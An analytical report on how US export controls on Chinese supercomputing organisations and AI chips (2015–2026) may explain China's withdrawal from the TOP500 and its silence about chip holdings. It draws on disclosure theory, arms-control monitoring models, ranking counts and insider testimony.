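# How US export controls affect what is known about Chinese supercomputers and AI chips

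## The export rules, the supercomputer ranking and the chips at issue

The United States restricts what Chinese organisations may buy from its chip industry. Since 2015 it has added Chinese supercomputing organisations to a blacklist called the Entity List, and since October 2022 it has also restricted sales of whole classes of chips to any buyer in China. Over roughly the same period, outsiders have come to know less about Chinese computing. From 2019 China kept its fastest supercomputers off the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines, and many Chinese companies stopped saying which AI chips they owned.

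The restrictions probably caused some of the silence, but it is harder to say how much. This matters because if governments ever agree to limit AI, they will need to know roughly how many chips each of them has, and it will be hard to count the chips of owners who have got used to hiding them from export officials.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods covered by US export rules must first get a licence. The law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019) that those goods include foreign products with a significant share of American content, and some products that foreign factories make directly with American technology or software. This last category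 matters a great deal for processors because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software. Its reach has varied from listing to listing.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. According to the June 2019 notice in the Federal Register (2019), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A Chinese organisation therefore has good reason to avoid the committee's attention.

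The US has restricted exports to Chinese supercomputing organisations in three rounds. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four of them to its Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which had both led the TOP500 ranking. The BIS notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), says that NUDT built them with American processors and boards, and that BIS believed the machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS promised to judge licence applications case by case.

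They also explained that they had given no warning because a party that knew a listing was coming might rush its purchases, or set up aliases and change addresses. NUDT did something similar after it was listed. By June 2019, according to the Federal Register notice, it had bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that the original listing had missed. Although NUDT hid its identity from sellers, it did not hide its computer. In 2018, three years after its listing, it upgraded Tianhe-2 with an accelerator of its own design and submitted the new result to the TOP500.

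The June 2019 round added five more organisations: Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers; Higon and two related chip companies in Chengdu, all tied to Sugon by ownership; and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, credits the Jiangnan Institute with the core chips of Sunway TaihuLight, then the third-fastest computer in the world. The official reason was that Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT led China's work on exascale machines, which can do at least a quintillion (10^18) 64-bit calculations a second, and that the work had military uses. An institute of the People's Liberation Army owned the Jiangnan Institute. The committee also noted that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses", which gave other Chinese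 firms a clear reason to say less in public. This time BIS applied a presumption of denial, under which it expects to refuse applications, and it changed NUDT's entry to the same policy.

In April 2021 BIS added seven bodies to the Entity List, again with a presumption of denial. Four were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three, Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, worked on processors. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, argued in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that supercomputers are vital to the development of most modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), gives less detail than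 the earlier ones. Officials wrote that all seven had bought American goods for activities that supported the Chinese military or weapons programmes. They named no particular machine or purchase, so a centre could not tell from the notice which disclosure, if any, had contributed to its listing.

### How a machine gets into the TOP500

A small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500 every June and November since 1993. Nobody has to take part. The owner of a machine, or often its manufacturer, runs a benchmark called Linpack (HPL) and sends in the result.

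Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large system of n linear equations in n unknowns, using the high-precision 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation needs. The solution takes about 2n³/3 calculations, and the computer's speed is that number divided by the time taken. With 20 million unknowns, a machine that sustains one quintillion calculations a second would need about an hour and a half. The equations alone would fill 3.2 petabytes of memory, so an outsider who knows the size of the problem can roughly estimate how much memory the machine has.

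The submission form covers much more than speed. A normal entry also gives the manufacturer, the processor, the number of cores, the network connecting them, the site and often the power draw. Some owners are vague about the site (the list has long contained entries for unnamed internet companies), but entries usually describe the hardware. These details are sensitive for a Chinese owner because the processor's name shows whether a foreign supplier sold the chips, and the core count shows how many.

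The compilers check that the figures are consistent, but they do not usually inspect machines. They also cannot make owners take part, and some owners have stayed out for reasons unrelated to export controls. The University of Illinois declined to enter its Blue Waters machine in 2012 because its managers thought Linpack a poor measure of useful work. A missing entry on its own is therefore weak evidence of anything. The Chinese case was striking because China had so many systems in the ranking to begin with. According to Kharon's *U.S. Bars Exports to Chinese Supercomputer Developers*, China had 219 systems in the June 2019 ranking and the United States had 116.

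### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for low-precision arithmetic. Training and running a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications, but each one can be rough, so the chips work mostly with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Nvidia's H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and at most about 67 trillion 64-bit ones. Some supercomputers use chips like the H100 and are good at both kinds of work. Other AI chips are close to useless for Linpack. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, manages only about one trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a company could own a hundred thousand of them and still make a poor showing in the TOP500. Gaps in the ranking therefore reveal little about who owns AI chips.

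Analysts who try to count AI chips need a common unit because the stock is so mixed, and they usually use the H100-equivalent. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, bases this unit on 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, an A100, from the generation before the H100, equals a little under a third of an H100, and an H20 equals about 0.15. Epoch AI puts legal Chinese imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to roughly 1.5 million actual chips.

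### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send China any chip that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips. The rule covered the A100 and the H100, for which the government had already required a licence by letter in late August. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had a slower connection. The same rule restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second within a set volume. The TOP500 lists theoretical peak next to measured speed, so a Chinese owner who submitted a large machine after the rule was issued would more or less be confirming that it fell under the control.

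In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so the A800 and H800 now required an export licence. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the much weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip, which made it harder for Chinese designers such as Huawei to build their own AI chips.

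The 2025 rules are harder to follow because several did not last. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, and three months later it reversed course, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then the Chinese government had become less keen on the chip, and Epoch AI notes that China itself restricted H20 imports. Owners who used only Chinese hardware could also face legal risk. In May BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules, since Huawei had probably obtained them through illicit use of American technology.

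The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended a listing automatically to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it in November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. While the rule could still return, Chinese groups have a reason to be vague about the ownership of companies as well as of other assets.

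In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The chips were to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. China's own restrictions were partly responsible. Beijing let in the first deliveries that August, one import licence at a time, and made buyers keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter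 and stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Its forecast for later quarters includes no such sales.

Chinese companies could also get computing power by using chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on sales to foreign subsidiaries. According to Asia Times, sellers need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer is not. Renting time on someone else's chips generally remained lawful until November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,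 Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million on BIS's scale, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm adds that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal, which leaves Chinese customers unsure about both past and future arrangements.

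For a Chinese buyer who was not on the Entity List, the position of the main Nvidia chips has been as follows.

| Chip | Legal to ship to China? |
|---|---|
| A100 | Without a licence until late August 2022 |
| H100 | In practice never; the licence requirement came before volume shipments |
| A800, H800 | Without a licence from launch (late 2022 and early 2023) until October 2023 |
| H20 | Without a licence from early 2024 to April 2025; with one from summer 2025 |
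| H200 | Only with a licence, after the December 2025 decision; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 |
| Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200 | Never |

A listed organisation needed a licence for every chip in the table at every date. For everyone else, the need for a licence depended on the date of shipment. An unlisted university that bought A100s in 2021 can lawfully keep using them, and its researchers can mention them in a paper today without admitting to a breach. A company that mentions B200s in a Chinese data centre is describing a breach of the export rules by somebody, although Epoch AI points out that selling such chips inside China is not a crime under Chinese law. The company risks its supplier being caught or being added to the Entity List itself.

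### Sanctions-induced opacity

Sanctions-induced opacity is the part of an owner's secrecy that would not exist without the threat of export controls or blacklisting. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require knowing what the same owner would disclose about the same machine if it had no reason to fear either. Much secrecy would remain even then, since companies in both America and China hide their computing capacity from competitors, and armed forces do not advertise what they use for weapons work. The two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate in Chinese supercomputing because the organisations with most to fear from the Commerce Department include NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute, which belong to the military and would have kept secrets anyway.

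The distinction determines how much secrecy should be attributed to the controls and how much information the United States could regain by relaxing them. An owner who stopped disclosing details for fear of a listing might resume if the threat went away, but one who is protecting a weapons programme would not. China also limits Nvidia purchases, so a company that doesn't disclose its H200s in 2026 may be hiding them from Beijing. Such secrecy falls outside the definition, even though Beijing's push for Chinese chips is partly a response to the American rules.

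## Theory: when a sanctioned owner hides, and what it hides

A well-known argument in economics implies that this kind of silence should not last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

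Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by labelling the box. The sellers with the fullest boxes label them first, which lowers the buyer's opinion of the remaining boxes, so the sellers with the next fullest boxes label theirs too, until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several facts about a product to report. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman would withhold only very bad news, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

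By this reasoning, anyone who owns a fast Chinese supercomputer should enter it in the TOP500, and outsiders should assume that a missing machine is slow or doesn't exist.

### Why owners with good news may stay silent

The result depends on conditions that often don't hold for Chinese computers. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, as a shopper can when a box has no label. But an outsider may not know that a data centre exists, let alone that its owner has declined to describe it.

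Disclosure must also be free, or nearly so. To extend Grossman's example, suppose that every number of apples is equally likely, that buyers pay a dollar for each apple they expect, and that a label costs the seller $10. If only sellers with fewer than t apples leave their boxes unlabelled, those boxes hold t/2 apples on average and sell for t/2 dollars. A seller with exactly t apples would earn t − 10 dollars by labelling, and is indifferent when t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples therefore don't disclose, and buyers expect about ten apples in an unlabelled box rather than none. If a label costs $50, nobody discloses.

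*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) uses the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a firm suffers when others in the market exploit what it has disclosed. A listing by the US Commerce Department is a similar harm, but a government imposes it. Unlike a flat charge for labels, this harm is greatest for the owners who would otherwise be first to disclose, because officials worry most about the most powerful machines. The silent group can then include both the best and the worst computers in China, and an outsider can't tell them apart from the silence alone.

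### The disclosure rule

A simple rule captures the owner's choice. Let B be the benefit of publishing a fact, Δp the amount by which publishing it raises the chance of a new sanction, and L the loss that the sanction would bring. The owner publishes if

B > Δp × L

B includes prestige, customers and investors, and can be large for a national supercomputing centre. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in late 2021 that China had two exascale machines it had kept out of the TOP500. China thereby gave up credit for reaching exascale first, with two different home-grown processor designs, and its engineers gave up international recognition. An AI company usually gains less by publishing a list of its chips, because it can describe its computing power privately to important customers and investors.

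Δp is the *added* chance of a sanction. If American officials already know about a machine from other sources, publishing adds little risk. Δp can even be negative, since documenting harmless civilian work might make a listing less likely. But owners have to guess Δp, and they can learn little from a notice as vague as the one of April 2021.

L depends mainly on how much the owner still needs from suppliers subject to American rules. The invented figures below compare an importer, who runs American chips and plans to buy more, with an owner who is already on the Entity List and buys Chinese chips.

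| Owner and disclosure | B | Δp | L | Δp × L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer, full TOP500 entry | $5m | 10% | $200m | $20m | Hide |
| Importer, speed only | $4m | 1% | $200m | $2m | Publish |
| Listed owner, chips made in China | $5m | 10% | $20m | $2m | Publish |
| Listed owner, Chinese chips made in a foreign factory | $5m | 10% | $200m | $20m | Hide |

With these numbers, the importer would publish a full entry only if doing so added less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk. The rule also assumes that owners care only about average losses. A director who could lose the whole centre would probably be more cautious.

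### What the rule predicts

Dependence on foreign inputs should increase secrecy. The benefit and added risk are the same in the first and third rows of the table, and the owners choose differently only because the importer has more to lose. If controls cause the secrecy, owners should become more open as they switch to Chinese suppliers. A test of this prediction has to consider where the chips are made as well as who designed them, because a processor designed in China may still come from a foreign factory that uses American technology, as in the fourth row.

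Owners can be expected to hide suppliers before they hide performance, because speed brings most of the prestige and officials can cut off a supplier they can name. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* presents a general theory of this behaviour for company managers who hold some information that would reduce the firm's value if released and some that would not. The result is selective disclosure, in which the owner publishes facts such as speed but withholds others, such as who made the chips. A careful owner might also withhold the core count and power draw, which look harmless but may allow an expert to work out which chip was used.

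Illegally obtained goods should be the best hidden. Admitting to having B200s in China, for instance, pushes Δp towards 1. Investigators can also trace the chips back to the smuggler and close the route for other buyers. Disclosure brings very little benefit, since few of the owner's customers care which chips it uses as long as the service is fast.

Finally, an owner with nothing left to lose may publish. NUDT's 2018 entry for Tianhe-2, submitted after NUDT was listed, seems to be only a rough example. NUDT still had something to lose because BIS was judging its licence applications case by case. NUDT's switch to a home-made accelerator may better explain the entry.

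This last prediction is also weaker because the owner may not decide what to announce. The Next Platform thought that the Chinese government, which had paid for the exascale machines, probably had the final say. A government would consider the potential losses of every Chinese centre and chip designer that might be sanctioned next, so it could reasonably silence a blacklisted centre that would itself have been happy to publish.

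### When a declaration doubles as a target list

An agreement to limit AI would probably begin with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists everything it holds so that inspectors have something to check against. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a party might refuse to provide one even if it intended to comply.

They model two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects cheating in a given period. If τ is too low, the other state will be tempted to arm in secret, so there is a minimum level of monitoring below which no deal can work. This minimum is higher if cheating is quick or would bring a large advantage. But monitoring can also expose other things, such as where a state's forces are weak, so there is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would do better to break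 the deal and exploit what it has learned. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The maximum comes from adding up the value of each side's best alternative to the deal. The monitoring state can attack or build up its own arms, using what it has learned from monitoring. The other state can shut the inspectors out and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than lasting peace, no division of the gains will keep both sides in the deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state would lose nothing by opening up further.

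Coe and Vaynman support the argument with historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection would have helped anyone planning a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. By contrast, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles after the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. These cases show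 that the problem is sometimes decisive, but not how often, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety.

The argument applies to export controls with little adjustment. Coe and Vaynman include sanctions, along with war and counter-arming, among the actions the monitoring state might take. Suppose China declared its AI chips by model, number, location and date of purchase. Inspectors would want those details, and perhaps serial numbers, to make sure nobody had counted chips twice or left some out. An American export investigator would want the same details to find out which chips had arrived illegally, who had supplied them and which companies to list. In the disclosure rule, the declaration raises Δp for every owner whose chips have a doubtful history, and a more thorough declaration raises it more.

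Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI computing and adds that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Export officials also look for bottlenecks when they choose what to restrict next, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Daley expects export-control authorities to carry out part of any agreement. On the American side, that could mean BIS itself. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and the doubts lead the other side to demand more access.

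Sanctions may be a harder case than the military ones. An attack or an arms race would also hurt the monitoring state, which gives it some reason to keep its word. Adding a company to the Entity List does the United States comparatively little harm, and officials could do it without formally leaving an AI agreement, so an American promise not to use the declaration for sanctions would be harder to believe. But owners of lawful chips who no longer need American supplies would risk little by declaring them. How much the problem matters depends on how many of China's chips have a doubtful origin, how much China still wants to import, and whether a remedy such as an amnesty could be made credible.

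### Other reasons for silence

**Ordinary commercial or military secrecy** would lead companies and armed forces to keep some secrets even if there were no Entity List. Military secrecy can also produce selective disclosure. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about how they worked. A later article by Green and Long, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might struggle to counter it. A Chinese chip that depends on one foreign factory meets neither condition, since it would be hard to replace and easy for Washington to cut off. A hidden supplier is therefore consistent with ordinary secrecy as well as with an attempt to avoid export controls.

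Other evidence better distinguishes commercial secrecy from fear of sanctions. If owners are quiet for commercial reasons, they should hide lawful chips as well as smuggled ones, and American companies should be about as secretive as Chinese companies in the same business. If owners fear sanctions, they should talk more freely about chips they bought legally, and should become quieter after a listing or a new rule. Timing alone is not conclusive, because competition in AI intensified soon after the October 2022 controls, and that by itself would have made companies more secretive.

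**Nothing worth showing.** Grossman's buyer may be right that a silent owner has nothing good to disclose. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". If Chinese owners are silent for this reason, there should be few other traces of their machines, such as research papers that could only have come from a very large computer, and the owners should return to the rankings once they have something impressive to enter. Export controls might still have caused the shortage by keeping chips out of the country. But an owner with no chips to disclose isn't hiding anything, so this would be an effect on Chinese computing power and doesn't count as sanctions-induced opacity.

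An owner might also bluff, staying silent so that others imagine it has more than it does. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that can refuse weapons inspections to create "deterrence by doubt". A stronger power that would attack an opponent it knew was unarmed may hold back if it isn't sure. Unravelling fails in their model because even an armed state may prefer not to show its weapons, for fear of looking like the kind of state that would pass them to terrorists. If every armed state showed its weapons, the bluff would fail because everyone would know that the silent states had none.

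Baliga and Sjöström also note that doubt about weapons lasts only if the benefits of having them publicly known, such as prestige, are not too large. Otherwise armed states would reveal them. Bluff is therefore a less natural explanation for secrecy about supercomputers, which governments build partly for prestige, than for secrecy about stocks of AI chips. Baliga and Sjöström's best-known example, Saddam Hussein, is also disputed. In their account, he kept up doubts about his weapons to deter his enemies. Coe and Vaynman, relying on a later study by Gregory Koblentz, reply that he was protecting himself from a coup and that there is no evidence for the usual story that he was bluffing to deter Iran.

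A bluffer wants outsiders to overestimate its computing power, so it should drop impressive hints that nobody can check. An owner afraid of sanctions would rather be underestimated or go unnoticed. Some owners may want to be overestimated by one audience and underestimated by another. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one enemy that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it looked strong, and finds conditions under which the country's best choice is to stay vague. A Chinese AI company that has to impress investors without attracting the US Commerce Department's attention is in a similar position.

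## The Chinese withdrawal from the TOP500: the counts and the testimony

China's withdrawal from the TOP500 is easier to date than any other part of its silence about supercomputers and AI chips, because the ranking comes out every six months. Counts of Chinese machines in successive editions help establish when their owners stopped submitting them. The main evidence of why they stopped is testimony from insiders, who have usually spoken to journalists anonymously, and it is weaker than the counts.

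### The counts

China overtook the United States in number of TOP500 systems in November 2017, with 202 to 143, according to Overclock3D's *China has now surpassed the US in the world’s TOP500 Supercomputer list*. Dou's *China Still Has Most Supercomputers on Top500 List* (2019) gives China 219 systems in June 2019. China's total peaked at 227 in November 2019 and was 226 in June 2020, according to Linux Adictos' *Top 500*. By June 2022 it had fallen to 173, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

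Most of the other totals below come from the organisers' announcements, such as TOP500 (2020). The last two come from a summary by the Belgrade physics institute IPB, *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

| Edition | Chinese systems | US systems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 | Overclock3D |
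| June 2019 | 219 | 116 | Dou |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | TOP500 |
| November 2020 | 212 | 113 | TOP500 |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 | TOP500 |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 | TOP500 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 | South China Morning Post |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 | TOP500 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 | TOP500 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 | TOP500 |
| June 2024 | 80 | 171 | TOP500 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 | TOP500 |
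| June 2025 | 46 | 173 | TOP500 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 | IPB |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | Xinhua |

The American figure for June 2025 looks doubtful. The organisers announced that the United States had gained two systems and now had 173, but they had already reported 173 six months earlier.

These totals are a poor guide to how many machines Chinese owners were submitting at any given time. A machine stays in the ranking until faster ones push it below 500th place or its owner retires it. Sunway TaihuLight took first place in 2016 and was still sixth in June 2022. If every Chinese owner had stopped submitting that month, the total would have fallen over several years instead of dropping to zero at once.

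China's total on the TOP500 fell from 173 systems in June 2022 to 18 in November 2026, nine editions later. The average decline was about 22% per edition, which halves the total roughly every 17 months.

That is much faster than the ranking as a whole turns over. The slowest machine in June 2025 had been 456th six months before, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025), so 44 machines, or about 9% of the list, had dropped off. If China's count had fallen by 9% per edition, it would still have had about 75 systems in November 2026.

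Ageing alone can still explain the faster decline, because most Chinese machines were slow. In November 2020 China's 212 systems had a combined speed of 564 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second). TaihuLight and Tianhe-2 accounted for 154 of those, and the other 210 systems averaged just under 2 petaflops each. American systems, also excluding their two fastest, averaged nearly twice as much. The speed needed to stay on the list was 1.87 petaflops in June 2023, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) puts it at 2.13 a year later. An average Chinese machine from 2020 would have dropped off the list between those dates.

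The June 2023 edition allows a more direct check. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) counted 44 new systems. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2023), the slowest system to stay on the list had been 456th on the previous one, so the machines that left were the bottom 44. China's total fell by 28, so at least 28 of those 44 must have been Chinese, although China held only about a third of the list.

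The latest drop is harder to attribute to ageing. China went from 30 systems to 18 in November 2026 despite adding a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes. At least 13 older machines must therefore have left the list in six months. The totals don't show whether all of them had speeds in the narrow range between the old entry threshold and the new one, or whether owners retired or withdrew some of them.

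System counts are also easy to inflate. Of the 44 new entries in June 2023, 19 were parts of one cluster at a single site of an unnamed software company. The Chinese manufacturer Lenovo had divided the cluster and submitted each part separately. Those 19 entries account for most of the American gain of 24 in that edition. Similar splitting may have inflated the Chinese total at its peak, when Lenovo and two other Chinese manufacturers, Sugon and Inspur, had the most systems on the list.

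The small machines that disappeared from the list accounted for little computing power. At 2 petaflops each, 155 systems add up to about 0.3 exaflops. The machines that China never submitted are a much larger gap. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who created Linpack and co-founded the TOP500, thinks China may have three exascale computers, Ling reports in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. Three such machines would have added at least a quarter to the 11.7 exaflops of combined speed on the November 2024 list.

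### When owners stopped submitting

Published accounts date the withdrawal anywhere from 2019 to 2023. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) describes LineShine's entry as a return after three years, which implies that China left in 2023. Hsiao (2024), in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions*, measures the decline from June 2023. But in May 2023, insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023) already described a gap of several years. In June 2021, the TOP500 organisers noted China's drop to 186 systems and admitted that they had no "definitive proof" of the reason.

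Most of the disagreement disappears if the largest machines are considered separately. Their owners stopped submitting results first. After Tianhe-2's upgrade in 2018, no new Chinese result reached the top ten until LineShine's in 2026. Owners of smaller machines, many of them companies, kept submitting for longer. The Chinese total was still rising in November 2019, five months after the United States put Sugon on the Entity List.

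Some Chinese owners were still submitting in 2022. The Chinese total was 173 in both November 2021 and June 2022, so new machines must have replaced any that dropped off the list. After that, submissions almost stopped. TechSpot counted one new Chinese system for 2023, as of June. The organisers found none in June 2024, November 2024 or June 2025.

The withdrawal therefore began with the flagships in 2019 and was nearly complete by 2023. Any explanation has to account for both dates, and the two groups of owners may have withdrawn for different reasons.

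### What insiders have said

The earliest report of a withheld machine concerns Sugon. The TOP500 came out on 17 June 2019, and on 21 June the Commerce Department announced the listing of Sugon and four other organisations (O'Keeffe, 2019, *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*). The following week, the South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* reported that Chinese decision-makers had kept Sugon's newest machines, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer centre in Beijing, out of the June ranking. The newspaper's sources, who withheld their names because the information was private, said that China did not want to worsen its trade dispute with the United States.

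The sources put the machines' speed at more than 200 petaflops and claimed a lead of more than 50% over the best American machines. The two figures don't quite match, because the leader, Summit, had scored 148.6 petaflops, and a 50% lead would require at least 223. Summit's theoretical peak was about 200 petaflops, so if the sources were quoting a theoretical figure for the Sugon machines, the machines' lead might have been small or non-existent.

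Owners have to submit results before the TOP500 is published, so the decision to withhold the machine must have come before Washington listed Sugon. But the sources spoke after the listing, when it was natural to see the decision as an attempt at restraint that Washington had failed to reward. They also described the motive broadly. Presidents Trump and Xi were about to meet at the G20 summit in Japan, and China might have wanted to avoid embarrassing the United States before the meeting even if it had no fear of export controls.

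A second decision to withhold results came in early 2021. The Next Platform dates the Linpack runs on China's two exascale machines to March 2021, a month before the United States added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List. In April, a contact at a Chinese facility well known to followers of the TOP500 told its reporters about the results off the record. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The next TOP500 list was not due until June, so someone had already decided by April not to submit the results.

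This is good evidence that some of the people who built and ran the machines wanted to publish. The contact apparently gave no reason for the decision. The Next Platform also asked leaders of national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe, who were outsiders too. They agreed that the motive was political but could not confirm a specific one.

In June 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the submissions told the South China Morning Post that Chinese institutes had "halted indefinitely" the supply of data to the TOP500 because of "trade frictions" with the United States. The scientist had no authority to speak to the media. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises supercomputing research, did not answer the newspaper's questions.

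That same week the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid affiliated with the Communist Party's main newspaper, gave fear of sanctions as part of the explanation. It warned that companies that excelled in the ranking might end up on the American blacklist. Two years later, its editorial *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024) called the ranking a tool that the Commerce Department uses to sanction Chinese supercomputing, and accused the department of emailing foreign companies to warn them off Chinese supercomputing conferences.

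The Global Times has an interest in blaming Washington for Chinese secrecy, and its editorial writers may not know why officials made the decision. But the fear they describe is plausible, because the 2015 listing notice named two supercomputers that had topped the ranking.

Dongarra is the witness whom journalists quote most, and his account has grown firmer over time. Interviewed for insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (June 2021), he could only guess that China was "holding back" because of "some kind of political thing". He was more specific in VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (September 2022). He suspected that the chips in the two exascale machines were designed in China but made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that the United States might stop TSMC from making more if China published the machines' real performance.

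In 2023 Dongarra visited Beijing for a workshop on exascale computing. Afterwards he speculated to Ling that having the world's number one computer might provoke further American restrictions. By the summer of 2024, Chinese colleagues had told him that they were not permitted to submit information about their machines. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* summarises the Wall Street Journal interview in which he said this.

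This last statement is the strongest of the four because it is based on what people in China said, though at second hand and without names. It is also consistent with The Next Platform's account of engineers who wanted to publish and could not. But a scientist may know that publication is forbidden and not know why.

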